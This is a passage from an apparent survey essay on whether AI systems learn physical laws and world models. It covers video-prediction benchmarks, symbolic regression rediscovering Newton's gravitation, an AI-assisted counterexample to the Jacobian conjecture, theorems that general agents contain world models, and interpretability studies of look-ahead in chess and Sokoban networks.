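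To find out which features count towards similarity, the researchers trained a model on, for example, red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. The ball turned into a square immediately after the opening frames, and a red square turned into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases, so the model matched by colour and changed the shape to fit. When colour competed with size, the size changed in all 202 cases. Comparing the features in pairs gave the order

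colour > size > velocity > shape.

As with the stars and moons, every training video fitted both "objects keep their shape" and "red objects are round", and the model followed the second rule. The exact order of the features may depend on the values chosen for them, such as speeds of 1.0 and 4.0 and sizes of 0.7 and 1.4, because a feature whose values differ more could be harder to override.

These models learned from a few kinds of simulated motion, so we can't infer from them what a much larger model would learn from varied footage. But holding out a range of speeds from training is a good way to test whether a model learned a law or only stored examples, since the law of inertia applies at every speed. A stricter test would also vary the strength of gravity, which Kang and colleagues kept constant, just as a stricter orbit test would vary the sun's mass.

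### Predicting filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues built Physics-IQ, a benchmark that tests models on real footage. They filmed 66 experiments in mechanics, fluids, optics, magnetism and heat, performing each one twice and recording it from three angles. A model receives either the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a text description, and has to generate the next five seconds. In one experiment, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes, so a model that reproduced ordinary domino videos would show too many of them falling.

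Three of the four measures compare where things move in the real and generated videos. The simplest divides the area where both videos show motion by the area where at least one does. If each shows motion in 100 squares and 50 of them coincide, the result is 50/150, or 0.33. Two real takes of the same experiment averaged 0.68 rather than 1, because small differences in friction or force change the outcome. The other two motion measures add timing or the amount of motion, and the fourth measure compares pixels. A score of 100 means that the generated videos match the real ones as closely as a second real take does. The benchmark has no human score for comparison.

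*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the Physics-IQ benchmark and found unclear or wrong descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos, and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. Correcting both and changing the scoring reordered the six models tested, with Wan 2.2 falling from first place to third. Sora 2 gained the most from the new descriptions, largely because it moved the camera less when given them, so its earlier score had partly measured how well it followed instructions.

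*Cosmos 3* (2026) reports high scores on the original benchmark, and *Get the Next Moment Right* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports high scores on the corrected version. The two scales are not comparable.

| Version and input | Best in early 2025 | Leading 2026 model | Leading 2026 model with outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, three seconds of video | 29.5 | 59.7 | 63.4 |
| Original, one frame | 22.8 | 43.8 | 48.9 |
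| Verified, three seconds of video | – | 44.67 | 47.40 |
| Verified, one frame | – | 36.42 | 38.41 |

The scores partly reflect help from other models. On the original version, a separate model selected the best of several candidate videos. On the corrected version, GPT-6 Astra planned each physical event and the video model drew it, so some of the physical knowledge came from the planner.

The progress is real, but a higher score could come from training on more clips similar to those in the test. It is hard to check what a commercial model was trained on, and predictions get partial credit for motion in roughly the right place. Filming each experiment at many settings, such as a series of drop heights, would be more informative, because a model that has learned the physical law should change its prediction by the right amount each time.

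### Surprise at impossible events

Researchers can also test a video prediction model without having it draw anything. They can show it possible and impossible events and use its prediction error as a measure of surprise, much as developmental psychologists measure how long infants look at each kind of event.

Meta's V-JEPA, the best-known example, is trained on videos with parts hidden. The network predicts an internal description of each hidden part instead of its pixels. Another part of the system learns to produce these descriptions, so they can leave out unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) argues that a network can gain some physical understanding from this kind of prediction alone, without built-in knowledge of objects. V-JEPA did very well on IntPhys, a benchmark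 of simple simulated scenes.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of IntPhys, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that disappear from view. Its 1,416 videos test models on four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their form, move continuously and remain solid. The videos come in sets of four. For example, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or continues straight. Each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed by recognising the outcome alone.

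| Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.40% | 53.75% | 53.49% |
| Cosmos-4B (predicts compressed video) | 85.42% | 49.41% | 48.84% |
| V-JEPA (predicts learned features) | 98.30% | 53.75% | 54.65% |
| V-JEPA 2 (predicts learned features) | 87.22% | 57.51% | 56.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (answers in text) | 56.39% | 55.63% | 56.10% |
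| People (majority of three) | – | 96.44% | 92.44% |

The first column supports the case for learned features, although Cosmos-4B also did well without them. That success hardly carried over to IntPhys 2, and did not carry over to GRASP, another set of possible and impossible videos. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 50.7% for the original V-JEPA on GRASP. Further training on video raised this to 55.6%, and adding physical measurements recorded over time raised it to 57.8%.

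Later work looked for physical knowledge inside the networks. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes on the activations of several models to recognise impossible events in IntPhys 2. The probes were roughly 55% to 68% accurate, and those for video generators did about as well as those for networks like V-JEPA 2. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), probes of a V-JEPA 2 model were about 58% accurate at distinguishing possible from impossible events, but about 98% accurate at classifying the video's appearance. Because the probes in both papers were trained on labelled examples, their scores are not directly comparable with those based on surprise, but their scores on impossible events are also far below human accuracy.

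Surprise seems to contain some useful physical information. *Improving the Physics of Video Generation with VJEPA-2 Reward Signal* (2025) used it to guide the video generator MAGI-1 and select among its videos, which raised the generator's original Physics-IQ score from 56.31 to 62.64. But a low score on IntPhys 2 doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant principle, because the model may have lost track of an object behind an obstacle.

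*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) warns that high scores can also mislead, because a model's average surprise over a whole scene may come from something other than the violation. A better test would measure surprise where and when the impossible event happens. It would also use small numerical violations, such as a ball that falls slightly too fast, because a model can learn that solid objects stop at walls without learning any law of motion.

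### What large video models can do without special training

The broadest claims about video models rest on tasks the models were not specifically trained to do. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) gives many examples from Google's Veo 3, which received only a picture and an instruction. These examples suggest that learning to generate video gives a model abilities it can use for other tasks. However, Veo uses a language model to rewrite its instructions, and the paper acknowledges that this language model probably solved some of the tasks.

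Video models also easily lose physical consistency when they have to reach a goal. In an example from *VGI-Bench* (2026), a laptop tilts but the cup on its lid stays where it is. *Apple-π* (2026) found that models generally do worse when a scene involves several laws, because they have to carry the position and speed resulting from one event into the next. Kang and colleagues' small models did manage a simple case, a collision followed by a bounce off a wall, after learning the two events separately. To tell whether the zero-shot examples reflect learned laws or stored cases, researchers would have to remove the language model's contribution and change the quantities that determine the outcome.

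### Two nearly identical scenes with opposite outcomes

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed such quantities directly in *The Flip Test*. A uniform box at the edge of a table falls if more than half of it extends past the edge. A picture with 46% of the box past the edge looks almost the same as one with 54%, but only the second box falls. The researchers made 300 pairs of this kind, half simulated and half based on everyday scenes, and had 11 video models continue both pictures in each pair.

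A model passed a pair only if it got both outcomes right, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%, and no model exceeded 5.3% on the simulated pairs. Scores fell below 25% because the models usually produced the same outcome for both pictures, which always fails a pair.

A second test added boxes at 38% and 62%. The steps from 38% to 46%, from 54% to 62%, and from 46% to 54% all change the picture by the same amount, but only the last changes the outcome. The video models changed their predictions about as often on the other two steps as on that one. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which answered in text from the same pictures, changed its answer on 61% of the steps that change the outcome and 15% of those that don't.

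Slightly inaccurate vision can't explain the failure. In a third test, the researchers moved objects through 30 positions on both sides of the boundary, and the three video models hardly changed their predictions, even at the most extreme positions. The pictures also contained enough information, because a program that wrote code to measure them was right more than 99% of the time. Kang and colleagues had suggested that pictures alone may be too ambiguous for such fine distinctions.

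When the prompt stated the correct outcome, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, so the model could often draw the correct outcome even when it could not predict it. Luo and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to misreading the physical state, because adding a physics simulator to the measuring program changed fewer than 1% of that program's answers. This shows that the physics was easy for the measuring program, but the video models may both misread the state and lack the physical rule. A prompt that gave the measurement without the outcome, such as "54% of the box is past the edge", would help distinguish these explanations, provided that a language model did not work out the outcome before the video was generated.

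## Systems that write the rule down

The program that used measurements to judge whether a box would fall off a table contained its rule explicitly, as text that people can read, run and correct. A network holds a rule implicitly when its weights produce the right answers without such text, as the network that learned to add modulo 113 does.

An explicit rule can be an equation, a program or a proof. Equations and programs can fit every known case and still be wrong elsewhere. A proof shows that a statement follows from its assumptions, but people can check each step without seeing a simple reason for the result. It also matters how much of the rule the system's designers supplied, and whether the system uses the rule when it acts.

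### Finding a formula for four measurements

Ordinary regression starts from a chosen formula, such as a straight line, and adjusts its constants to fit the data. Symbolic regression searches for the formula as well. Suppose someone measures a force F at four distances r:

| Distance r | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force F | 12.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The search then works as follows:

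1. Choose the building blocks, here r, constants, and the four operations of arithmetic.
2. Generate many short formulas from them.
3. Adjust the constants in each formula to make the sum of its squared errors as small as possible.
4. Keep the best formulas of each length, change or combine parts of them, and return to step 3.
5. Choose a formula that balances accuracy against length.

Here are four formulas that the search might keep:

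| Formula | Symbols | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.28 | 1 | 84.2 | – |
| 9.97 / r | 3 | 15.8 | 0.84 |
| 12.07 / (r × r) | 5 | 0.021 | 3.31 |
| 12.13 / (r × r) − 0.04 | 7 | 0.017 | 0.09 |

The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the error shrinks from one row to the next, divided by the number of added symbols. The inverse-square formula clearly has the highest score. Adding a constant to it reduces the error a little, probably by fitting the noise in the measurements.

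The formula 35.9 − 33.4r + 10.75r² − 1.15r³ fits all four measurements exactly, but this is no evidence for it, because a cubic has four adjustable constants and can pass through any four measurements taken at different distances. A fifth measurement at a distance of 5 would show that it is wrong, since it predicts a force of −6.1 there and the inverse-square formula predicts 0.48.

### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

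Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered Newton's law of gravitation from NASA data on the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They first trained a neural network and then searched for a formula that matched one part of it. Searching for a formula directly in the orbits would have been very slow, partly because the search would also have had to find the masses.

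The network represents each body by a node and each pair of bodies by an edge. Every body i has one adjustable number, mᵢ. For each pair, a small neural network takes the two numbers and the displacement between the bodies, and computes a force. The program adds up the forces on each body and divides by its number to get its acceleration:

aᵢ = (Fᵢ₁ + Fᵢ₂ + …) / mᵢ, with Fᵢⱼ = −Fⱼᵢ.

Training adjusts the weights and the 31 numbers together until the predicted accelerations match the observed ones. Each number acts as a mass because it divides a force to give an acceleration. Lemos and colleagues fixed the sun's number at 1 and left the others free.

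The network was trained on 30 years of data and tested on the next three. The relative squared error of its accelerations was about 0.2%, which corresponds to a typical error of 4% to 5%. Simulated orbits followed the real ones at first but drifted away after several months.

For the symbolic regression, the researchers took 500 examples of the forces that the trained network computed. The search tested more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best score was

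F = −G m₁m₂ **r** / r³,

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and r is its length. Dividing the displacement by r³ leaves a force proportional to 1/r², so this is Newton's law.

The researchers then replaced the force network with the formula and estimated the masses again. The average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The estimates were least accurate for bodies that barely affect any others in the data, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. As in the simulated orbits, a planet's mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies.

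The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, so it does not exactly describe what the network computed. The network had learned an approximation to the law, and searching for short formulas removed many of the errors.

### How much of the law the design supplied

The researchers built two of Newton's three laws of motion into the network before training. The network divided force by mass to get acceleration, and it gave the two bodies in each pair equal and opposite forces. They also assumed that forces act between pairs and add up, and that a single constant describes each body. They rotated the data at random during training, which encouraged the network to treat all directions alike, and they gave the formula search the distance between the bodies as a ready-made input.

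Training and search still had to find how the force depends on the masses and the distance, though the assumptions narrowed the possible dependence on mass. Bodies at the same distance from the sun accelerate at the same rate whatever their masses, so the force on a body must be proportional to its own mass. If the forces between two bodies are equal and opposite, the force must also be proportional to the other body's mass. The assumptions constrained the dependence on distance much less, so finding it is the more impressive part of the result.

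Lemos and colleagues say that the method worked only because of these inductive biases, and that no method can discover a theory without some assumptions. Newton also had the laws of motion to work with. Their result is good evidence that a program can complete a theory from real data when people supply the framework, but much weaker evidence that a general-purpose network would find the framework itself. The orbit transformer, which had no built-in laws of motion, did not yield the law of gravitation.

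### Knowing a law without using it

Large language models can write down Newton's law of gravitation before they see any data from the task, because their training text contains it many times. However, they will not necessarily use it to make a prediction.

Vafa and colleagues tested this in a small experiment, and the language models mostly failed to fill in the missing forces on a planet. The researchers prompted each model as a physics expert, told it that the planet orbited a sun at the origin in a two-body system, and set no limit on its reasoning. Symbolic regression gave simpler formulas for these predictions than for the orbit transformer's, but confirmed that the predictions were poor. The researchers caution that the formulas may be simpler because the test used fewer solar systems.

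The models could state the law but did not reliably apply it. Applying it requires recognising that the law is relevant, matching its symbols to the given numbers, and calculating correctly. A model can recite the formula without being able to do any of this, just as a person can recite the winning rule in Nim and still miscount a heap.

The experiment does not show which step failed. The models may not have recognised the problem, since the prompt did not call the numbers forces. They also had to write out hundreds of values and may have miscalculated some. Telling the models in half of the prompts that the numbers were forces would help separate these explanations. A large improvement in their predictions would mean that the main difficulty was recognising when the law applied.

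The experiment also can't show whether a language model can discover a law, because the model could have learned the correct one from physics textbooks. A test of discovery would need data that follow an unfamiliar law, such as a force that falls with the cube of the distance. Ideally, the model would also choose its own measurements, as a scientist does.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

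New games are a good source of rules that a system cannot recall. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, presses keys or clicks, and has to work out the rules and the goal.

Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, measured how quickly a network can learn such rules. They identified 69 recurring mechanics in 20 of the games. A mechanic is a rule for how an action or collision changes part of the screen, such as the rule that a certain tile rotates any piece placed on it. Each occurrence of a mechanic that the network observes counts as one exposure.

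Their network, WARC, has 35 million weights. It is pretrained on recordings of other games, then run on a recording of a person playing a new one. It predicts each next screen from the last three screens and actions, compares the prediction with the real screen, and adjusts its weights before the next move. The researchers scored only the cells that a mechanic changed, because copying the previous screen would already get 98.8% of all cells right. A mechanic counted as learned if accuracy on its cells reached 80% and stayed there until the end of the recordings.

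| Method | Accuracy on changed cells | Mechanics learned |
|---|---|---|
| WARC | 69.1% | 81% |
| WARC without pretraining | 35.0% | 49% |
| Lookup of similar earlier changes | 32.9% | 23% |
| WARC without updates in the new game | 18.4% | 14% |

WARC started with almost no knowledge of the new mechanics, and its accuracy on their first occurrence was 3.7%. It needed a median of 74 exposures to learn a mechanic, counting those it never learned as learned at their last exposure.

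To check for memorization, the researchers let WARC learn from one recording, then tested it on other recordings of the same game without further updates. After 10 to 19 exposures, it was about 80% accurate on key presses in situations the first recording had not shown, and about 70% accurate on clicks, so it had learned something more general than individual screens. But it was only about 40% accurate on clicks in the next level.

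Once WARC had learned how an object moved, it also predicted movement the first time a wall blocked the object. In these cases it correctly predicted no change in only 58% of the cells that should have stayed the same, compared with 89% for the version without updates. The earlier examples were consistent with both "this key moves the object" and "this key moves the object unless something blocks it". The missing condition would be easy to see and add in a written program, but WARC's rule is spread across millions of weights, and only further examples can correct it.

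A simple game-playing program used predictions to find actions that led to unfamiliar screens. Better predictions raised its efficiency score from 0.15 to 0.46 on a scale of 0 to 100. Perfect predictions raised it only to 1.39, and the program still never completed a level in five of the 25 games. It looked at most two steps ahead and had no model of the goal. The test with perfect predictions separates knowledge from its use more clearly than the planet experiment does, because the program had access to every consequence of its actions and still chose badly.

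The low scores reflect this simple program, not the best available systems. Onoda and colleagues cite an August 2026 NVIDIA report of a system that reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3. They also cite language-model agents that write a game's rules as code and repair the code as they play. A person can inspect this code, and the agent can run it to test a plan.

### A counterexample before its explanation

In mathematics, a system can produce a result that is certainly correct without giving a reason for it. In July 2026, for example, an AI system produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939. It was one of several AI results on well-known problems that year, and anyone can check it with school algebra and some calculus.

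The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant is calculated from its derivatives. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map is one-to-one nearby, meaning it sends different points close to that location to different places. The conjecture states that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is one-to-one overall and another polynomial map reverses it.

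Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a map in three dimensions that breaks this rule. With u = 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy),

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second point.

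In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof checker Isabelle. They note that Alpöge's announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

#### Why the map works

None of this explains why such a map exists, and Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that its existence looks unlikely. The Jacobian determinant of three polynomials of degree 7 can have terms up to degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, but the polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao's figures are 1,299 and 120, but the argument is the same.) He concludes that a brute-force search was unlikely to find the map.

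Mathematicians soon found an explanation, which Tao presents in terms of multiplying polynomials. Take (z − 1)(z − 2)(z − 3). There are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one:

- (z − 1) × (z² − 5z + 6)
- (z − 2) × (z² − 4z + 3)
- (z − 3) × (z² − 3z + 2)

Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same product. A slight change to one of these pairs moves its roots only slightly, so the linear factor's root cannot jump to one of the others. Multiplication is therefore one-to-one near each pair but three-to-one overall, as a counterexample requires.

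The remaining problem is to express this in three ordinary coordinates. A linear and a quadratic polynomial together have five coefficients, and constraining these with two well-chosen equations leaves a three-dimensional set. Tao shows by calculation that polynomials can relabel this set as ordinary three-dimensional space. He calls this step a miracle and says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

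The explanation made it possible to build more examples. Gao (2026) recounts in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that Gallagher published an infinite family the day after the announcement, and that Speyer explained the construction three days later using the tangent lines of a curve. Several tangents can pass through one point, so a map that sweeps along them reaches that point several times. Gao extends the idea to give counterexamples in every dimension above two, but the two-dimensional conjecture remains open.

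#### Did the system supply the reason?

The published result was the map, and most of the reasons came later. Mathew told Fortune that people could check the map but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

Fable may still have had a reason. If brute force was hopeless, something must have narrowed the search, and that may have been an idea close to the later explanations. Shortly after the announcement, SonOfLilit wrote in the forum post *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* that nobody had published the model's reasoning. SonOfLilit had one copy of Fable write hints from the finished map and another copy follow them. This reconstructs a possible route to the map but is not evidence of how Fable originally found it.

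*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives another possible route. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, none of its components can be a product of two nonconstant polynomials. The paper's method is to start with x + x²y + x³z, which equals x(1 + xy + x²z), and look for two simple polynomials that complete a map with a constant determinant. Any such map is a counterexample. A few simple choices may have been enough to find one, although the author made them after seeing Alpöge's example.

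Fable did not choose the problem by itself, but AI also helped people with the explanations. Gao claims the main idea and framework as his own but credits Claude Fable 5 with help on the proofs, and Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and check calculations.

In Roytburg's article, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggests that understanding a result means being able to regenerate it from the idea. He can reject the claim that 131 × 137 is four million without multiplying, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. Gallagher's and Gao's constructions meet this standard for the counterexample, since they produce new maps from a general idea. To find out whether Fable met it at the time, someone would have had to ask it, before the explanations appeared, for a different counterexample in which more points go to the same place.

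## When a capable agent must contain a model of its world

Asking a system for a different counterexample tests its understanding, and new requests can also show what an agent has learned about its environment. If an agent handles a wide enough range of requests, we can work out from its choices how the environment responds to its actions, even if the agent never writes anything down. Researchers at Google DeepMind proved a version of this claim in 2025. Their theorem applies only to agents much more versatile than a game champion, and it doesn't show that those agents plan. The evidence for planning comes from studies of networks that play chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

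The theorem bears on an old dispute about whether an intelligent agent needs a model of the world. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent could act intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Many later agents have been model-free, meaning they learn a policy from rewards without an explicit model of their environment.

### The conditions of the theorem

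*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses "world model" to mean a model of how the state changes, not just a representation of the state. For every state s, action a and possible next state s′, the model gives an estimate of the probability p that taking a in s leads to s′.

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent must see the whole state, the transition probabilities must never change, and every state must be reachable from every other.

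The goals are instructions such as "get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step". Each part of a goal specifies acceptable states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also contain alternatives joined by "or". Its depth n is the number of parts in its longest alternative.

The agent receives a goal as input and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if δ = 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 50% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

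If all these conditions hold, an observer who knows only the agent's policy can calculate an estimate p̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles longer goals. Even an agent with a high δ must have an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough goals. When an action has only one possible result, p is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero, so the observer recovers that part of the model exactly.

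The bound is weak for rare events. If p is 0.001 and n is 21, the allowed error is about 0.01, ten times p. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the condition.

### An example with two actions

Suppose an agent can either press a machine's faulty button or wait. Pressing always stops the machine when it is running, but starts it only 70% of the time when it is stopped. Waiting changes nothing. An observer who doesn't know the 70% figure can infer it from the agent's choices.

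The machine is running at first, and the observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Press first, then get at most k successful starts in ten attempts.
- Wait first, then get more than k successful starts in ten attempts.

The agent's first action commits it to one alternative. Its best choice depends on which outcome is more likely:

| k | Chance of at most k starts | Chance of more than k starts | Best first action |
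|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Wait |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Wait |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Press |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Press |

The observer asks for the agent's first action at each k, without needing it to make the ten attempts, and looks for the k at which that action changes. A perfect agent switches to pressing at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10 = 0.7.

An agent with δ = 0.5 can choose the worse alternative as long as its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. The agent can therefore choose either action at k = 6 and k = 7, but must choose the better one at k = 5 and k = 8. The switch comes at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8. Ten attempts correspond to a goal of depth 21, for which the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.205. With 1,000 attempts, this bound falls to about 0.02.

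Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171, with 500 steps and goals based on up to ten repetitions, to 0.031, with 10,000 steps and up to 600 repetitions. The method still worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's condition, so good average performance can be enough in practice.

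However, these agents already planned with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that an observer can extract a model from an agent's choices, but not that a model-free agent would have learned one. For the agents trained on 500 steps, increasing the repetitions from 10 to 600 lowered the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own inaccurate models.

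### Agents that choose at random

The original theorem does not cover agents that sometimes choose at random or environments that the agent sees only in part. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both. The extension also works with a smaller set of goals, each offering only two alternatives.

For agents that choose at random, δ must be below one half. With the faulty machine, for example, an agent could toss a coin to choose between pressing and waiting, then do its best at whichever it chose. The chances of the two alternatives add up to 100%, so it would succeed half the time at every k. That is always at least half the best possible chance, even though the agent has no information about the button.

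### Agents that adapt when causes change

An earlier theorem deals with changes to the environment instead of changes to the goal. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision, such as assessing a patient's risk, and then receives a score. They describe the environment as a network of causes, specifying which variables directly affect which others and with what probabilities.

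The researchers then allow a large family of changes, such as fixing the value of a variable or shifting it by some amount. The agent is told what has changed but gets no further training. If its expected score stays within δ of the best possible score after every such change, an observer can recover an approximate causal model from its decisions. The model covers every variable that affects the score, including those the agent can't see. It is exact for a perfect agent (δ = 0). For small δ, its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may leave out weak causal links.

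One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

Performing well when the environment changes requires more knowledge than achieving many goals in an unchanging environment. Suppose infection and fever usually occur together. An agent can predict both accurately without knowing which causes the other. Once some patients have taken a drug that lowers their temperature, the agent needs to know that the drug has not cured the infection.

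The result has a few technical exceptions and assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. The 2025 theorem allows actions to have effects but assumes that the transition probabilities never change. Neither theorem covers an agent that acts on an environment whose causes are also changing.

### What the theorems do not require

An agent that cares only about the next step does not need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that we cannot use the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind to narrow the range of any transition probability. If such an agent wants to start the stopped machine at the next step, it should press the button whether pressing works 1% or 99% of the time. The probability matters when the agent must compare longer courses of action.

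The theorems also don't require the agent to store its model as a separate component or to use it for planning. In principle, an agent could look up its first action in an enormous table with an entry for every goal, and the observer could recover the same probabilities from that table. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that the policy encodes a model, not how the agent uses it.

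The model also does not have to be compact. In the experiment with 20 states and five actions, it was a list of 2,000 probabilities. A similar list could describe a falling stone, with one entry for each combination of height and speed, without containing the law that connects them. That list would be useless on the Moon, where gravity is weaker. The theorem about changing causes requires a more general model, but tables of probabilities also satisfy it.

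It is also hard to know whether a real agent meets the conditions. The bound on failure applies to every goal in the required set, including long and unusual ones, but a benchmark tests only a sample. If an agent fails more often than the bound allows on some goals, an observer can still extract an estimate from it, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the estimate is accurate.

#### Why a game champion does not qualify

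A program that plays only to win has one goal, so an observer cannot ask it the questions the proof requires. On the Nim board with one heap of 2 counters and 100 single counters, a champion can memorize the winning first move and need not be able to respond to a request such as "leave an odd number of counters". An expert plays the best move from every position, but it too has only the goal of winning.

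Most games also break the condition that every state is reachable from every other. In Nim, for example, counters never return to the board. Starting a new game after each one ends would fix this, but the program would still have a single goal.

A complete world model of Nim would describe which counters remain after each move and how the opponent is likely to reply. It would not have to contain the winning nim-sum rule, which is a shortcut for choosing moves. An agent with enough computing power could choose correctly without the rule by searching every line of play. The theorems are about knowledge of an environment's dynamics, which can be complete without a compact rule for acting well.

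### Looking ahead in chess

There is direct evidence that one chess network plans, although the theorems don't predict this. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero with its external search turned off. The network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

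The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. (The rook move is the third move here, because both players' moves count.)

To test this, the researchers changed a detail of the board, such as by adding or removing a piece, and ran the network on the altered position. They then copied the activations for one square into the network's run on the original position. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the third move ended lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the changed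 square and the one where the first move ended, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. When the researchers set the single number that controls this connection to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. A fall of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

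A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one.

However, the evidence comes from puzzles that favour look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The study also followed only one line of play, so it could not show that the network compares alternatives.

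*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How it looks ahead depends strongly on the position.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small maze. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. This irreversibility puts Sokoban outside the 2025 theorem but makes planning very useful.

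Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent trained to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. Its recurrent network has three layers and runs through them three times before each action. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Probes that read the network's activations predicted these directions far better than probes that read the raw board. The predictions from the activations, combined across squares, often formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

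To find out whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers designed 400 levels with a short route and a long one. In half of them the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added probe directions to the activations to remove the short route from the plan and insert the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route:

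| Edited layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely from one set to the next, but the probe directions worked better in every layer.

The plans also improved with time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the probes' predictions increasingly matched its later behaviour. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from this extra time only once the probes could read its plans well.

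*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found plans in the network that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes moves in circles, which gives it more time to compute.

#### How the network builds a plan

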